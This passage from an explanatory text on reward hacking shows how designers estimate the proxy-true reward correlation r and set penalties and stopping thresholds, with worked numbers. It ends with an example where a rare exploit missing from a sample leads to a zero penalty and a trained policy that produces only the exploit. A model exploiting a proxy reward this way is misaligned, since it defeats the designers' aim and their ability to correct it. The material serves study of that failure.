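A designer can estimate either number from the same kind of sample she would use to choose b, in which experts judge the true value of the reference policy's answers. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for r with a standard formula and using its low end. If 100 judged answers have a correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent interval is 0.46 to 0.71. With 1,000 answers, it is 0.56 to 0.64. The researchers also propose training a policy that comes reasonably close to the best result for every plausible r, but they haven't tested this.

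The designer may not need a precise θ for the stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their threshold to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. In the recommender example, she would pause when the news runs out and ask people whether more video would be good for them. She could use that one answer to decide whether to continue and to improve the proxy.

Rare exploits are a problem for sampling here, as they are in the choice of b. If the reference policy produces the exploit in the three-answer example only once in 100,000 answers, the true r is 0.9995 and the penalty from *Correlated Proxies* has a weight of 0.016, which is enough to keep the exploit's share below 0.1 percent. But a sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain no exploit, and the proxy equals the true value in all the other answers. The designer will therefore estimate r as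 exactly 1 and set the penalty to zero, and the trained policy will produce only the exploit. She can't detect the mistake from the margin of error, because the formula gives zero when the sample correlation is 1.
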